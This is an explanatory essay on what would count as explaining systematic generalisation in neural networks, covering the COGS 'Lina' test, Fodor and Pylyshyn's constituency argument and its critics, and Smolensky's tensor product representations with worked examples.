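# What counts as explaining systematic generalisation in neural networks

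## Systematic generalisation and what there is to explain

Systematic generalisation is correct behaviour on new combinations of familiar parts. People show it constantly in language. For example, someone who has met a new name in one sentence can understand it in a different grammatical position in the next. Some artificial neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting numerical weights on training examples, show it too, though less reliably. Cognitive scientists, philosophers and machine-learning researchers disagree about what would explain it in a network.

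*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) includes a small, well-studied test of systematic generalisation. A network learns to translate English sentences into logical formulas. Only one of about 24,000 training items contains the name "Lina", in a sentence like "Lina gave the bottle to John", and Lina is never the object of a verb. After training, the network is given sentences such as "A cat rolled Lina". The correct formula has three parts: there is a cat, the cat is the agent of a rolling (the one who does it), and Lina undergoes the rolling. The third part is written `roll.theme(x_2, Lina)`, where x_2 stands for the rolling. The network therefore has to write "Lina" in a slot where the name never appeared in training. In *ReCOGS*, Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) trained small transformers (the network design behind current language models) on this task from twenty different random starts. On average,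 the transformers produced exactly the right formula for 74.4% of such sentences, compared with 5.3% for LSTMs, an older network design.

The ability is patchy even in transformers. Kim and Linzen tested both lexical generalisation, where a known word appears in a new position, and structural generalisation, where a type of phrase does. For example, phrases like "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects in the training data, but the test includes "The cake on the table burned". *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) points out that small transformers trained on the original data score at or near zero on structural generalisation, but close to 100% on many lexical cases. An explanation of the successes should also help explain the failures.

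### Behaviour and representation

Systematicity is related to systematic generalisation but different from it. A mind or network is systematic if its abilities come in related groups, so that if it can understand "Ann loves Bill", it can also understand "Bill loves Ann". None of these abilities has to be new. A network that saw both sentences in training could understand both without generalising. The Lina networks generalise on about three sentences in four but fail on the rest, so they are not fully systematic.

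Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, surveyed the tests in use and found that researchers often fail to distinguish two properties. Behavioural systematicity is a pattern in what a system does. Representational systematicity requires that its internal representations actually be built from the same reusable parts, not just that it behave as if they were. A network with this second property would use the same internal state to represent Lina when she gives the bottle and when the cat rolls her. Vegner and colleagues compare the distinction to the one linguists draw between competence (what a system's make-up enables it to do) and performance (what it does on a given occasion).

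It is risky to infer a network's underlying ability from its success or failure on a test. Vegner and colleagues draw a warning about success from animal psychology. In one standard task, an animal sees a pair of identical items, say two red shapes, and has to choose which of two further pairs is also identical. Psychologists had taken success to show a grasp of the relation "same", but later experiments found that certain animals were responding to the amount of variety in the display, without reasoning about relations. Failure can also mislead. In the original formulas, every variable consists of three separate symbols, an "x", an underscore and a number. When Wu and colleagues deleted every "x" and underscore and trained fresh networks, the score on the Lina sentences rose from 74.4% to 91.9%. A good part of the original shortfall therefore came from the notation, since the English sentences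 and their meanings had not changed.

According to Vegner and colleagues, success on a test that really does demand systematic behaviour establishes systematic representations only for those who already accept, as the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988, that such behaviour requires them. Anyone else has to look inside the network, and needs some idea of what to look for. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) say that an internal state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and the system uses the information. If a network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) reveal whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, they meet the first condition. To check the second, researchers remove the information and see whether the network now gets its verbs wrong.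 Millière and Buckner add that a representation must also be capable of being mistaken, which requires a theory of what the state has the function of representing.

### Three questions under one word

Explaining systematic generalisation can mean answering at least three questions. The first is why a particular network gets a particular new case right. The second is what internal steps it takes to do so. The third is why all systems of a certain kind are systematic, so that there are no minds that can think only one of two related thoughts.

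One can answer the question about the single case without examining the network's internals. Moisio and colleagues did so for "The cake on the table burned" by varying the training data. With the original data, their transformers scored 0.0% on sentences of this kind. Accuracy rose to 32.0% when the data included another type of complex noun phrase ("a man painting the spaceship") in both subject and object position, but was only 0.2% when the added phrases appeared only as subjects. Runs varied widely, so the 32.0% is rough, but the contrast is clear enough. They conclude that the training data must show several kinds of noun phrase in the same positions before a network will treat noun phrases as interchangeable. They call this type diversity, and they find that it matters for single words as much as for phrases. The same reasoning would make the success with Lina unsurprising, because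 the training data contain plenty of other names in both positions. This explains what in the training made the difference, but not what the network does between reading "Lina" and writing the name into the formula.

Quite different steps could lead to the same formula. Bruns (2025), in *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing*, wrote a program by hand in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. The program tags each word with its possible parts of speech and compares the sentence with 19 flat templates, such as noun phrase, verb, noun phrase. It then writes out the formula symbol by symbol, without ever assembling phrases into a tree. On a variant of Kim and Linzen's test, it was right on all 1,000 sentences of the same type as "A cat rolled Lina", and on 92.2% of those with a phrase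 like "the cake on the table" as subject. So a high score is not evidence that a network builds trees. Bruns's program still has word classes and slots, however, so the result does not show that a network could do without parts altogether. Nor does a handwritten program show how trained networks work. But Bruns used it to predict 96% of one category of errors that trained transformers make, which hints that they may work in a similarly flat way.

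Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, regard the question about whole kinds of system as the original challenge to neural networks. On their reading, nobody in the 1980s debate denied that a network could behave systematically. They imagine a population of minds whose language has exactly four sentences, made from two names and one relation: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. The simplest way to store so small a language is as a list. A mind with the full list behaves perfectly, but the list doesn't explain why all four sentences are there, since a list could just as well have three. They call a mind with such gaps "punctate". If every mind in the population has all four sentences, they argue, we need a description in which the sentences share parts, even if each sentence is in fact stored whole.

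This last question presupposes that every system of the kind is systematic. Most parties to the debate grant this for human speakers, but it is doubtful for trained networks. Kim and Linzen trained each of their designs five times, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights and the order of the examples. Average accuracy on new combinations varied with a standard deviation of 6 to 8 percentage points, and results on individual types of sentence varied much more. A researcher who had traced every step in one successful run would still have to explain why the other runs differ, and whether any design or training method reliably produces systematicity.

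### Marr's levels

Much of the debate uses vocabulary from the neuroscientist David Marr, whose book *Vision* (1982) distinguished three levels at which one can understand an information-processing system. He illustrated them with a cash register.

Explaining a device at the computational level means saying what it computes and why that is the right thing to compute. A cash register adds, which is appropriate because a customer's total should not depend on the order in which the cashier rings up the goods. Explaining it at the algorithmic level means saying how it represents numbers and what procedure it uses to get from input to output. It might use decimal digits, adding from the right and carrying, or it might use binary. The implementational level concerns the physical parts that carry out the procedure, such as gears in an old machine or transistors in a new one. Two registers can always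 produce the same totals while using entirely different representations, procedures and parts.

For a neural network, researchers usually put the weights and activations at the implementational level and ignore the chips underneath. A functional specification, meaning a statement of which outputs a system gives for which inputs, belongs to the computational level. The question about internal steps belongs mainly to the algorithmic level. The question of why many systems share a profile does not clearly belong to any one level, because the answer might be a common algorithm, design or training history. An explanation at Marr's computational level covers why a function suits a task. With a trained network, one can also ask how training led to that function, which is a separate question because a function can suit a task without training ever finding it.

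### What a transformer computes

A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors in Wu and colleagues' transformers had 300 numbers each, while those in large language models have thousands. At first, the vector for "Lina" depends only on the word and its position. A series of layers then revises it based on the other tokens. The Lina networks had two layers for reading the sentence and two for writing the formula, while large models have dozens of layers.

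Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between positions. A head multiplies x_i, the current vector at position i, by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. It then takes the dot product of q_i with the key k_j of each position j that it can draw on, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. The head scales these numbers and applies the softmax function, which turns them into positive weights a_ij that add up to 1. The head's output at position i is the weighted sum of the values, Σ_j a_ij v_j, multiplied by one more learned matrix. Queries and keys therefore determine how much information position i receives from each position, and the values contain that information. In networks that turn one text into another, some heads compute their queries from the output so far and their keys and values from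 the input text.

This division of labour gives a network one way to handle Lina. Suppose that, when the network is about to write who was rolled, some head's query matches the key of whichever noun follows the verb, and the value carries that noun's identity. The head would then copy "Lina" as readily as any other name, even if the name had never appeared in that position before.

The layer then adds to x_i the output of its heads and the output of a feed-forward block, a small network that works on each position separately. The running sum at each position is called the residual stream. Every later layer reads from it and adds to it, so information from an early layer can remain available to much later ones. The residual stream is also a convenient place for an intervention, which is a deliberate change to a network's internal activations. A researcher can overwrite the vector at one position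 after one layer, run the remaining layers as usual, and see how the output changes.

### Two standards of explanation

On the classical account, systematicity comes from symbols made of constituents, which contribute the same content wherever they occur, and from processes that respond to those constituents. Explaining why a network gets "A cat rolled Lina" right therefore requires finding its constituents and showing that they affect its output. Changing the state that stands for Lina into the one for Emma, with the rest held fixed, should yield a formula in which the cat rolls Emma. Shared constituents are also supposed to answer the question about kinds of system, because a mind that builds two related thoughts from the same parts has what it needs for either. A modern way to test such a claim is causal abstraction, which compares interventions on a network with matching interventions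 on a simpler algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that the mapping between system and algorithm must be restricted if the explanation is to shed light on behaviour not yet observed.

On functional accounts, it can be enough to specify the function the network computes and say why it came to compute it. For Lina, the specification would be that the network maps every name to formulas in the same way, in both subject and object position (with exceptions, given the 74.4%). The network would have come to compute this function because its training data, training objective and design together favoured it over one that treats each name separately. How the network computes the function internally is a separate question, so two networks that compute the same function for the same reasons have the same explanation, even if their internal steps differ.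 Evidence for such an explanation can come from experiments like those of Moisio and colleagues, who changed the training data and checked whether the generalisation appeared or disappeared as predicted.

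## The classical argument that systematicity needs constituent structure

The demand for constituents goes back to Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. Their target was connectionism, the view that the mind is a network of simple connected units whose connection strengths change with experience. Their complaint was that connectionists could not explain why thinking is systematic. The argument has four premises:

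1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. This is no accident. A theory of the mind has to explain why there are no minds with only one of these thoughts. It is not enough for the theory to allow minds that have both.
3. Symbols with constituents explain it. If both thoughts consist of the same parts, and mental processes respond to those parts, then whoever can think one can think the other. No other explanation is on offer.
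4. A network either has no representations with constituents, and so leaves systematicity unexplained, or it has them and merely implements a symbol system.

Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that networks are not an alternative to the classical account. At best, they argue, a theory of networks describes how a classical mind is implemented.

An older argument for constituents started from the premise that people can in principle understand infinitely many sentences. Many connectionists rejected this idealisation because nobody understands more than a finite number. The newer argument assumes only that people's linguistic abilities come in related groups. Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrate it with a phrase book. Someone could memorise the foreign words for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never know their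 language in this way, although they do learn vocabulary piecemeal, and knowing "cat" does not help them with "deciduous conifer".

### Constituents and structure-sensitive processes

A classical constituent is literally part of the larger representation, so it is present whenever the whole is. The expression "A&B", meaning "A and B", contains "A" in the way that a written sentence contains its words. Fodor and Pylyshyn mean this as a claim about physical structure. If the brain is a classical system, some physical relation among brain states must correspond to the relation between part and whole, and the physical counterparts of the symbols must cause the system's behaviour.

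This rules out some things that look like constituents. Many connectionists represented a concept such as "cup" by activity across many units, one of which might stand for "has a handle". "Has a handle" is related to "cup" in meaning, as "unmarried" is to "bachelor", but the phrase is not part of the word. A researcher may also label a unit "A&B" in a diagram, but only the label has "A" as a part, and the network would run the same way with a different label.

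A process is structure-sensitive if it operates on a representation because of its form. To illustrate this with the inference from "A and B" to "A", Fodor and Pylyshyn imagine a machine that writes expressions on a tape and follows one rule: whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears, write P. Given "A&B", the machine matches P to "A" and Q to "B", then writes "A". Given "(A∨B∨C)&(D∨E∨F)", where ∨ means "or", it matches P to everything in the first bracket and writes "A∨B∨C". Because the rule specifies only the form of an expression, it also covers expressions that have never been on the tape.

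Fodor and Pylyshyn compare this with a network in which one unit stands for A&B and another for A, with a connection that lets the first excite the second. The network correctly infers A from A&B, but inferring C from C&D requires separate units and a separate connection. So a network could infer P from "P and Q and R" without being able to infer it from "P and Q". They claim that real minds have no such gaps.

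The classical account requires the expressions that a mind's rules operate on to be explicit, but the rules themselves need not be. An engineer can wire the rule about P&Q into the machine without storing it as text. The absence of a written rule from a neural network is therefore no evidence against a classical account of it.

### The four-sentence language

Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine a small language with the sentences aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb, where a is John, b is Mary and R is "loves". We can use it to count what each theory allows.

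Suppose a mind stores each sentence as a separate item without parts. It could then store any subset of the four sentences, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible minds. Eight of them have exactly one of aRb and bRa, and this list theory rules out none of those eight.

Now suppose a mind has the relation R, a set of names, and a rule that xRy is a sentence for any names x and y in the set. Such minds can differ only in which names they have. A mind with no names has no sentences, one with only a has aRa, one with only b has bRb, and one with both names has all four sentences. Only four of the sixteen selections remain, and none of them includes aRb without bRa.

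The count also shows which abilities should go together. Aizawa (2020) points out in *Some theoretical and empirical background to Fodor's systematicity arguments* that someone might be able to think that John loves John but not that John loves Mary, because they have no concept of Mary. He applies the same reasoning to the loss of an ability. If one symbol without parts, ♥, means that John loves Mary, and another, ♣, means that Mary loves John, then losing ♥ gives no reason to expect the loss of ♣. If the thoughts have parts, a person who loses the concept of John can no longer think either thought.

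When the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think another, the two thoughts are also about the same things. But one can imagine a mind in which the ability to think that John loves Mary came with the ability to think that the cat is on the mat. Aizawa argues that shared constituents explain both why the abilities come together and why the thoughts have a common subject matter, whereas someone who believes in unstructured symbols would have to explain each separately.

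Goodale and Mascarenhas concede that a mind might store each sentence whole. This fits poorly with Fodor and Pylyshyn's requirement that constituents be physical parts that affect behaviour, because no state that stands for John plays a role when such a mind uses aRb. Something else must then explain why the list of stored sentences is complete, perhaps how these minds acquired it. The example therefore supports a claim about the theorist's description rather than about the parts of minds.

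### Is thought as systematic as claimed?

Fodor and Pylyshyn treat the systematicity of human thought as obvious, and they would bet that animal thought is systematic too. Otherwise, they say, there would be animals that could learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle, but could never learn to choose one of a triangle larger than a square. Johnson (2004), in *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought*, doubts that even language, the supposed model case, is systematic.

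Johnson starts from the philosopher Robert Cummins's 1996 definition. A system is systematic if, whenever it can process a sentence, it can also process the variants that result from rearranging the constituents or, more strongly, from swapping in others of the same grammatical category. English often violates the stronger condition. "Put" and "stow" are both transitive verbs, but "John stowed his gear" is a complete sentence and "John put his gear" is not. Similarly, "show" cannot be replaced by "describe" in "Alice showed Martha the book", nor "full" by "fond" in "The basket is full".

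Johnson has two objections to the obvious reply that the categories are too coarse and that "show" and "describe" belong in different ones. First, if we split a category every time two of its members behave differently, members of a category become interchangeable by definition, so there is nothing left to explain. Second, the categories linguists use overlap. We can say "the meat boiled", with the meat as the thing heated, and we can say "Mary ate" without mentioning any food. "Cook" allows both patterns. Johnson explains this by placing "cook" in two categories at once. Giving it a separate category would leave its resemblance to "boil" and "eat" unexplained.

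These examples refute the idea that any two words of the same familiar category are interchangeable. They cast less doubt on the pair about John and the girl, because Johnson deliberately asks whether sentences are grammatical, while the argument's premise is about what people can understand and think. He accepts that an ungrammatical sentence can have a clear meaning, and most people would understand "Alice described Martha the book". Fodor and Pylyshyn also admit that they do not know exactly how systematic natural languages are. Aizawa therefore thinks the challenge is to explain why thought is as systematic as it is. A modest number of real connections would be enough to raise this challenge, because the list theory gives no reason to expect any.

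Johnson's doubts about thought itself are harder to answer. Cummins observed that "Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can think that Mary loves John" seems obvious largely because one sentence is a rearrangement of the other. It doesn't follow that the thoughts are related in the same way, and Johnson adds that introspection is a poor guide to how the mind works. Cummins did think perception offered a clear case, since anyone who can imagine two objects in space can imagine them with their positions switched. Johnson replies that he can imagine a small black box inside a large glass sphere, but not the large sphere inside the small box.

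Aizawa points to better evidence than intuitions about John and Mary. Linguists observed in the 1960s that speakers who have met a limited sample of sentences go on to understand a great many new ones. This systematic generalisation is evidence for systematicity, because the ability to understand some sentences evidently brings with it the ability to understand others. Aizawa states the connection as a counterfactual (a claim about what would be so if things were different), namely that a person would not have one ability unless they had the other. This statement does not mention parts, so the premise does not assume the conclusion. McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, also defends the claim that thought is systematic against critics who deny it or say they cannot understand it.

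Johnson also argues that a claim of systematicity has content only if we fix the categories beforehand, and this applies directly to networks. If a network accepts "John loves Sue" and rejects "Sue loves John", we could say that it has failed to learn a systematic language, or that it has learned one in which "John" and "Sue" belong to different categories. Some such classification is always available. Kim and Linzen fixed the categories beforehand when they treated "Lina" as a name like any other and specified which formulas would count as correct. This is much harder to do for thoughts, because nobody can observe their categories.

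### Why the pattern needs a mechanism

If the pattern is real, a connectionist could stipulate that every network with a unit for aRb also has one for bRa. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that this only restates what needs explaining. Some mechanism would have to ensure that nature never produces a network with one of these units but not the other, and they say the only known mechanism is classical architecture.

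That last claim described the state of knowledge in 1988, so later discoveries could overturn it more easily than the rest of the argument. A training process might be such a mechanism. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* that a single network with compositional abilities (building and understanding wholes from parts) would not contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn, who set no limit on what a network could implement. They argue that a training method that reliably produced such networks, however, would contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn's main criticism. Woydt and colleagues examined a leading candidate for such a method, as did Goodale and Mascarenhas, and both groups found that the trained networks still made unsystematic errors.

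Even if a training method reliably produced systematic networks, a defender of the classical account could reply that the networks might all have learned to use constituents. The classical account would then explain what happens inside each network, and the training would explain why so many networks work that way.

### Can a symbol system have gaps?

Constituents might not guarantee systematicity either. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026) summarises this objection, which Aizawa raised in earlier work. A symbol-processing machine could have separate symbols for John, Mary, Jane, loves, hates and fears, and a program that lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but none of these sentences with the names swapped. The machine builds its sentences from parts, and the meaning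 of each sentence depends on those parts and how they combine. Yet it can represent John's loving Mary but not Mary's loving John.

Goodale and Mascarenhas accept that such systems are possible and give their own example. I(x, y, z) means that x introduced y to z, and the names a, b and c stand for Ann, Bill and Claire. If any name can go in any position, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 formulas. Suppose instead that the names are divided into two groups, {a} and {b, c}, and that the first position takes only names from the first group and the other two positions only names from the second. Only four formulas remain: I(a, b, b), I(a, b, c), I(a, c, b) and I(a, c, c). The system can represent Ann introducing Bill to Claire, but not Bill introducing Ann to Claire.

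They reply that this system needs a more complicated rule, and that somebody would have to explain why it has one. Symbol systems are systematic by default. Fodor and Pylyshyn had argued similarly that a theory needs extra assumptions to produce a gap in systematicity if it has shared constituents, and to avoid one if it doesn't.

The difference in complexity between a list of sentences and a grammar grows with the vocabulary. With one relation and n names, there are n² sentences of the form xRy. For 100 names, a list needs 10,000 entries, while a grammar needs 100 names, one relation and one rule. For only four sentences, the list is probably simpler. Leaving a sentence out shortens the list but usually lengthens the grammar, which then needs an exception.

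But simplicity explains the absence of gaps only if something, perhaps evolution or learning, makes minds favour simple grammars. The explanation would then need both constituents and a preference for simple rules, and training might also give a neural network that preference. The preference can't be strong enough to exclude all extra rules, since English has many restrictions like those on "put" and "describe".

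Eponon and colleagues report Aizawa's argument that making a grammar recursive does not remove the problem. A recursive grammar has rules that can apply to their own output, so from any sentence S it can form "not S", "not not S" and so on. Recursion guarantees some connections among sentences, but not the one between "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". For any finite set of sentences, someone can write a recursive grammar that produces some of them and leaves out others.

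The objection relies on a standard of explanation that Aizawa illustrates with an example from astronomy. Mercury and Venus never appear on the opposite side of the sky from the Sun. Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, could predict this only by adding an assumption that tied their motions to the Sun's. In Copernicus's system, it follows from the fact that both planets circle the Sun inside the Earth's orbit. By this standard, a network theory that adds the assumption that all networks are complete does not explain systematicity, and neither does a classical theory that adds the assumption that grammars have no gaps.

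Transformers may have constituent parts without being guaranteed to generalise systematically. Eponon and colleagues call them compositional in a meaningful sense, because they combine representations of individual tokens, but note that this does not ensure correct recombination. The Lina networks, for example, made their errors even though the name started from the same vector in every sentence, apart from an adjustment for position. A classicist can fairly answer that parts at the input are not enough, because later layers must also preserve and respond to them.

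### A mathematical attempt to rule out gaps

Steven Phillips and William Wilson wanted more than an appeal to what symbol systems do by default, so they turned to category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes objects through the maps between them. According to Goodale and Mascarenhas, Phillips and Wilson aimed to identify exactly the symbolic theories that cannot fail to be systematic. Their account uses universal constructions, of which the product of two sets is a simple example.

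A product of sets X and Y is a set P with two maps, p₁ from P to X and p₂ from P to Y. For any set Z and any maps f from Z to X and g from Z to Y, there must be exactly one map u from Z to P such that p₁(u(z)) = f(z) and p₂(u(z)) = g(z) for every z in Z.

Let X be the set of possible lovers and Y the set of possible beloveds, both equal to {a, b}. The set of all four ordered pairs meets the condition, with p₁ giving the first member of a pair and p₂ the second. If (b, a) is removed, the remaining three pairs are not a product. Suppose Z has a single member, which f sends to b and g sends to a. The map u would have to send that member to the missing pair, so no such map exists. A mind that forms its thoughts about love as a product of lovers and beloveds therefore cannot have a gap, and needs no separate rule to prevent one.

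This explains why minds that use products are systematic, but not why a mind should use a product rather than an incomplete set of pairs. Aizawa raised much the same question about grammars. The definition also doesn't specify physical parts. Aizawa's four unstructured symbols would form a product too, if maps gave the lover and the beloved for each symbol. So the mathematics supports requiring that roles and fillers be recoverable from a representation, which is weaker than requiring that they be literal parts of it.

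Blackmon, Byrd and colleagues (1999), in *Systematicity and The Cognition of Structured Domain*, go further and argue that any complete scheme of representation, classical or not, can explain systematicity. Classicists might answer that non-classical schemes explain it only in an unprincipled way. Blackmon and colleagues reply that this answer makes the dispute less empirical. They are right that the dispute has changed, since both sides can now describe both systematic and unsystematic systems, and they disagree about which descriptions involve arbitrary assumptions.

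### The implementation horn

The last premise is a dilemma for connectionists, and its first horn is that networks have no constituents. Fodor and Pylyshyn consider a proposal to represent "John loves Mary" by three active units: John-as-agent, loves, and Mary-as-patient (the one affected). They object that John-as-agent and John-as-patient are different units with nothing in common, so a network could have one and lack the other. They also object that the units don't show who does what to whom when there is more than one event. For "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally", the active units would be John-as-agent, Bill-as-agent, Mary-as-patient, Sally-as-patient, loves and hates. The same six would be active for "John hates Mary and Bill loves Sally". A designer could add a unit for every combination, such as John-as-lover-of-Mary, but would soon need about as many units as there are sentences.

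That criticism is fair to this proposal, but not to every network. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* (1990), Chater and Oaksford reply that connectionists had often tried to build structured representations into networks, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement. The best-known attempt is Paul Smolensky's, which uses tensor products to combine roles with fillers. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin rejected it.

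The second horn of the dilemma applies to networks that do have constituents. As McLaughlin puts it, a network theory that explains systematicity by implementing a language of thought, meaning a system of mental symbols with constituents, is not an alternative to the theory that there is such a language. Fodor and Pylyshyn compare the brain with the VAX, a computer of the period. A VAX is also a network, in which activity passes between elements that switch at a threshold, but at the level at which it handles symbols it is a conventional computer. So knowing that the brain is a network of neurons does not settle how it represents things.

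Fodor and Pylyshyn also consider a position between the two horns, on which a network has structured representations but all its processes are associative. Association depends on how often things have occurred together, not on which part of a representation is the agent and which the patient, so the structure would have no effect on the processing. They think this approach failed for earlier associationists and would fail again.

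Fodor and Pylyshyn have no objection in principle to networks that implement symbol systems, and they accept that such a network could do whatever a symbol system does. A network's behavioural success, even a perfect score on new sentences, therefore cannot refute their argument on its own.

If researchers found constituents in a transformer and showed that these controlled its output, they would vindicate the classical explanation for that network, and connectionism would lose its claim to be a rival theory of cognition. They would still have learned a great deal about the transformer, including which activations carry out the symbolic steps. Fodor and Pylyshyn could treat such details as irrelevant to psychology because they concern the mind's hardware, but anyone studying the network itself needs them.

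The dilemma also assumes that every network falls clearly on one side or the other. A trained network might represent "John loves Mary" as a single vector with no separate part that stands for John. Later layers might still recover John as the lover, usually correctly but with failures in unusual sentences. On Fodor and Pylyshyn's definition, this vector has no constituents, because the whole can be present without the part. If recovering and using the part is enough, the vector does have constituents, and the network at least approximately implements a symbol system.

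## When a constituent does causal work

Whether "John" counts as a constituent of a single vector for "John loves Mary" depends on which of three claims is meant. The strongest is that the symbol is present, meaning that it occurs as part of the whole wherever the whole occurs. A weaker claim is that the symbol is recoverable, meaning that some procedure could extract it from the vector. The third is that the system uses whatever represents John, meaning that changing it while holding the rest fixed changes the output as expected.

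In a written sentence, a constituent is present, recoverable and used. The word "John" is on the page, a reader can pick it out, and replacing it with "Sue" changes what the reader understands. In a network, a constituent may meet only some of these conditions, and much of the dispute that followed Fodor and Pylyshyn's paper was about whether recovery and use are enough without presence.

### Tensor product representations

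The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky uses tensor products to put structure into a vector without giving each part its own place. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, treats a structure as a set of bindings, each of which pairs a filler with a role. Every filler has a vector f_i and every role a vector r_i. Their tensor product, f_i ⊗ r_i, is the grid of numbers one gets by multiplying each entry of f_i by each entry of r_i. The representation of the whole structure is the sum of these grids:

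s = Σ_i f_i ⊗ r_i

To keep an example small, leave out the verb and let Ann be (1, 1), Bill (1, −1), the role of lover (1, 1) and the role of beloved (1, −1). Ann and the lover role can share the same numbers because fillers run down the side of the grid and roles along the top. Ann as lover is then [[1, 1], [1, 1]], where the first inner bracket is the top row, and Bill as beloved is [[1, −1], [−1, 1]]. Adding the two gives "Ann loves Bill":

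[[2, 0], [0, 2]]

For "Bill loves Ann" the bindings are [[1, 1], [−1, −1]] and [[1, −1], [1, −1]], which add up to:

[[2, 0], [0, −2]]

The roles are needed to distinguish the sentences, because a plain sum of the two names is (2, 0) whoever loves whom.

Recovering a filler is called unbinding. To find the lover in "Ann loves Bill", we multiply the grid by half the lover vector, (½, ½). The top row gives 2 × ½ + 0 × ½ = 1 and the bottom row gives 0 × ½ + 2 × ½ = 1, so the result is (1, 1), which is Ann. Multiplying by half the beloved vector gives (1, −1), which is Bill. We halve the role vectors because each one multiplied by itself gives 2. Multiplying one by the other gives 0, so the other filler disappears.

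Smolensky proves that exact unbinding is possible whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Unbinding may require calculating a separate set of vectors, because the role vectors themselves work only if they are at right angles, as they are here. If the beloved role were (1, 0) instead, multiplying by the lover vector would return Ann mixed with half as much of Bill.

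Ann is therefore recoverable from [[2, 0], [0, 2]], but she is not present in it. Both bindings have a non-zero number in all four places, so every entry of the sum mixes the two people, and deleting an entry would not remove Ann. The scheme still avoids one of Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaints, that a unit for John-as-agent and a unit for John-as-patient have nothing in common. The grids for Ann as lover and Ann as beloved differ, but the network makes both from the vector (1, 1).

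### Recovery without use

The same example shows how a filler can be recoverable without playing any part in what a system does. Suppose a later stage of a network must answer "Is Ann the lover?" and has trained only on "Ann loves Bill" and "Bill loves Ann". It could learn to unbind the lover and compare the result with Ann. It could also learn to look at the bottom-right entry and answer yes to 2 and no to −2. Both methods give the same answers on the training sentences, but they diverge on "Ann loves Ann" and "Bill loves Bill".

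| Sentence | Grid | Lover, by unbinding | Bottom-right entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann loves Bill | [[2, 0], [0, 2]] | (1, 1), Ann | 2 |
| Bill loves Ann | [[2, 0], [0, −2]] | (1, −1), Bill | −2 |
| Ann loves Ann | [[2, 0], [2, 0]] | (1, 1), Ann | 0 |
| Bill loves Bill | [[2, 0], [−2, 0]] | (1, −1), Bill | 0 |

A network that unbinds gets all four right. The shortcut doesn't help with the last two, because the entry it relies on is 0 in both. Yet both networks receive the same representations, so Ann can be recovered equally well from either network's input.

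An intervention can show the difference between the two networks without any new sentences. Adding (Bill − Ann) ⊗ lover, which is [[0, 0], [−2, −2]], replaces Ann with Bill as the lover and leaves the beloved unchanged. The grid for "Ann loves Bill" becomes [[2, 0], [−2, 0]], which is the grid for "Bill loves Bill". The network that unbinds correctly changes its answer from yes to no. The shortcut now reads a 0, which gives no answer. So the filler does causal work in the first network but not in the second. A researcher who can read "Ann" out of a network's activations therefore hasn't yet shown that the network does so too.

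### The objection that absent constituents cannot be causes

In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published in 1990), Fodor and McLaughlin deny that Smolensky had met the classical challenge. They stipulate that one expression is a classical constituent of another only if it occurs whenever the other does. Ann's vector fails this condition because it does not occur when the network is in the state [[2, 0], [0, 2]]. It would occur only if something then unbound the lover.

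Fodor and McLaughlin could define "classical" as they liked, so the stipulation alone proves little. Aydede (1997), in *Language of Thought*, thinks their real worry was about causes. If a constituent isn't actually there, no process can respond to it, and a structure that no process responds to cannot explain what the system does. Fodor and McLaughlin also accused Smolensky of confusing a representation that has structure with one that merely represents structure. The word "triangle", for example, represents something with three sides but does not have three sides itself. Tetzlaff (2006), in *Bee-ing There*, defended the same position. He holds that patterns of activity have no parts that are themselves representations, and that a network's next state depends on the activity of individual nodes and the strengths of their connections.

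A related complaint was that a vector has no unique decomposition. The grid [[2, 0], [0, 2]] is the sum of Ann-as-lover and Bill-as-beloved, but it is also the sum of (2, 0) ⊗ (1, 0) and (0, 2) ⊗ (0, 1), which involve neither Ann nor Bill. Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, replies that the same is true of sentences, since "Jack loves Jill" can be cut into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". A classical machine's wiring makes it split the sentence at the spaces, and a tensor product network's wiring likewise determines which roles it unbinds.

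Guarini's reply seems right, and it also weakens the worry about causes. A wind from the south-west has a northward component, although no separate northward wind is blowing and the same wind could be described with other axes. If a cart stands on a north–south rail, the northward component determines how fast the wind pushes it, and the rail settles which axis matters. Similarly, a process that unbinds the lover settles which component of the grid's activity matters. If Fodor and McLaughlin insisted that only separate tokens are causes, they would have to deny that the northward component moves the cart. The fact that nodes respond only to activity levels doesn't help their case, because the transistors in a classical computer likewise respond only to voltages.

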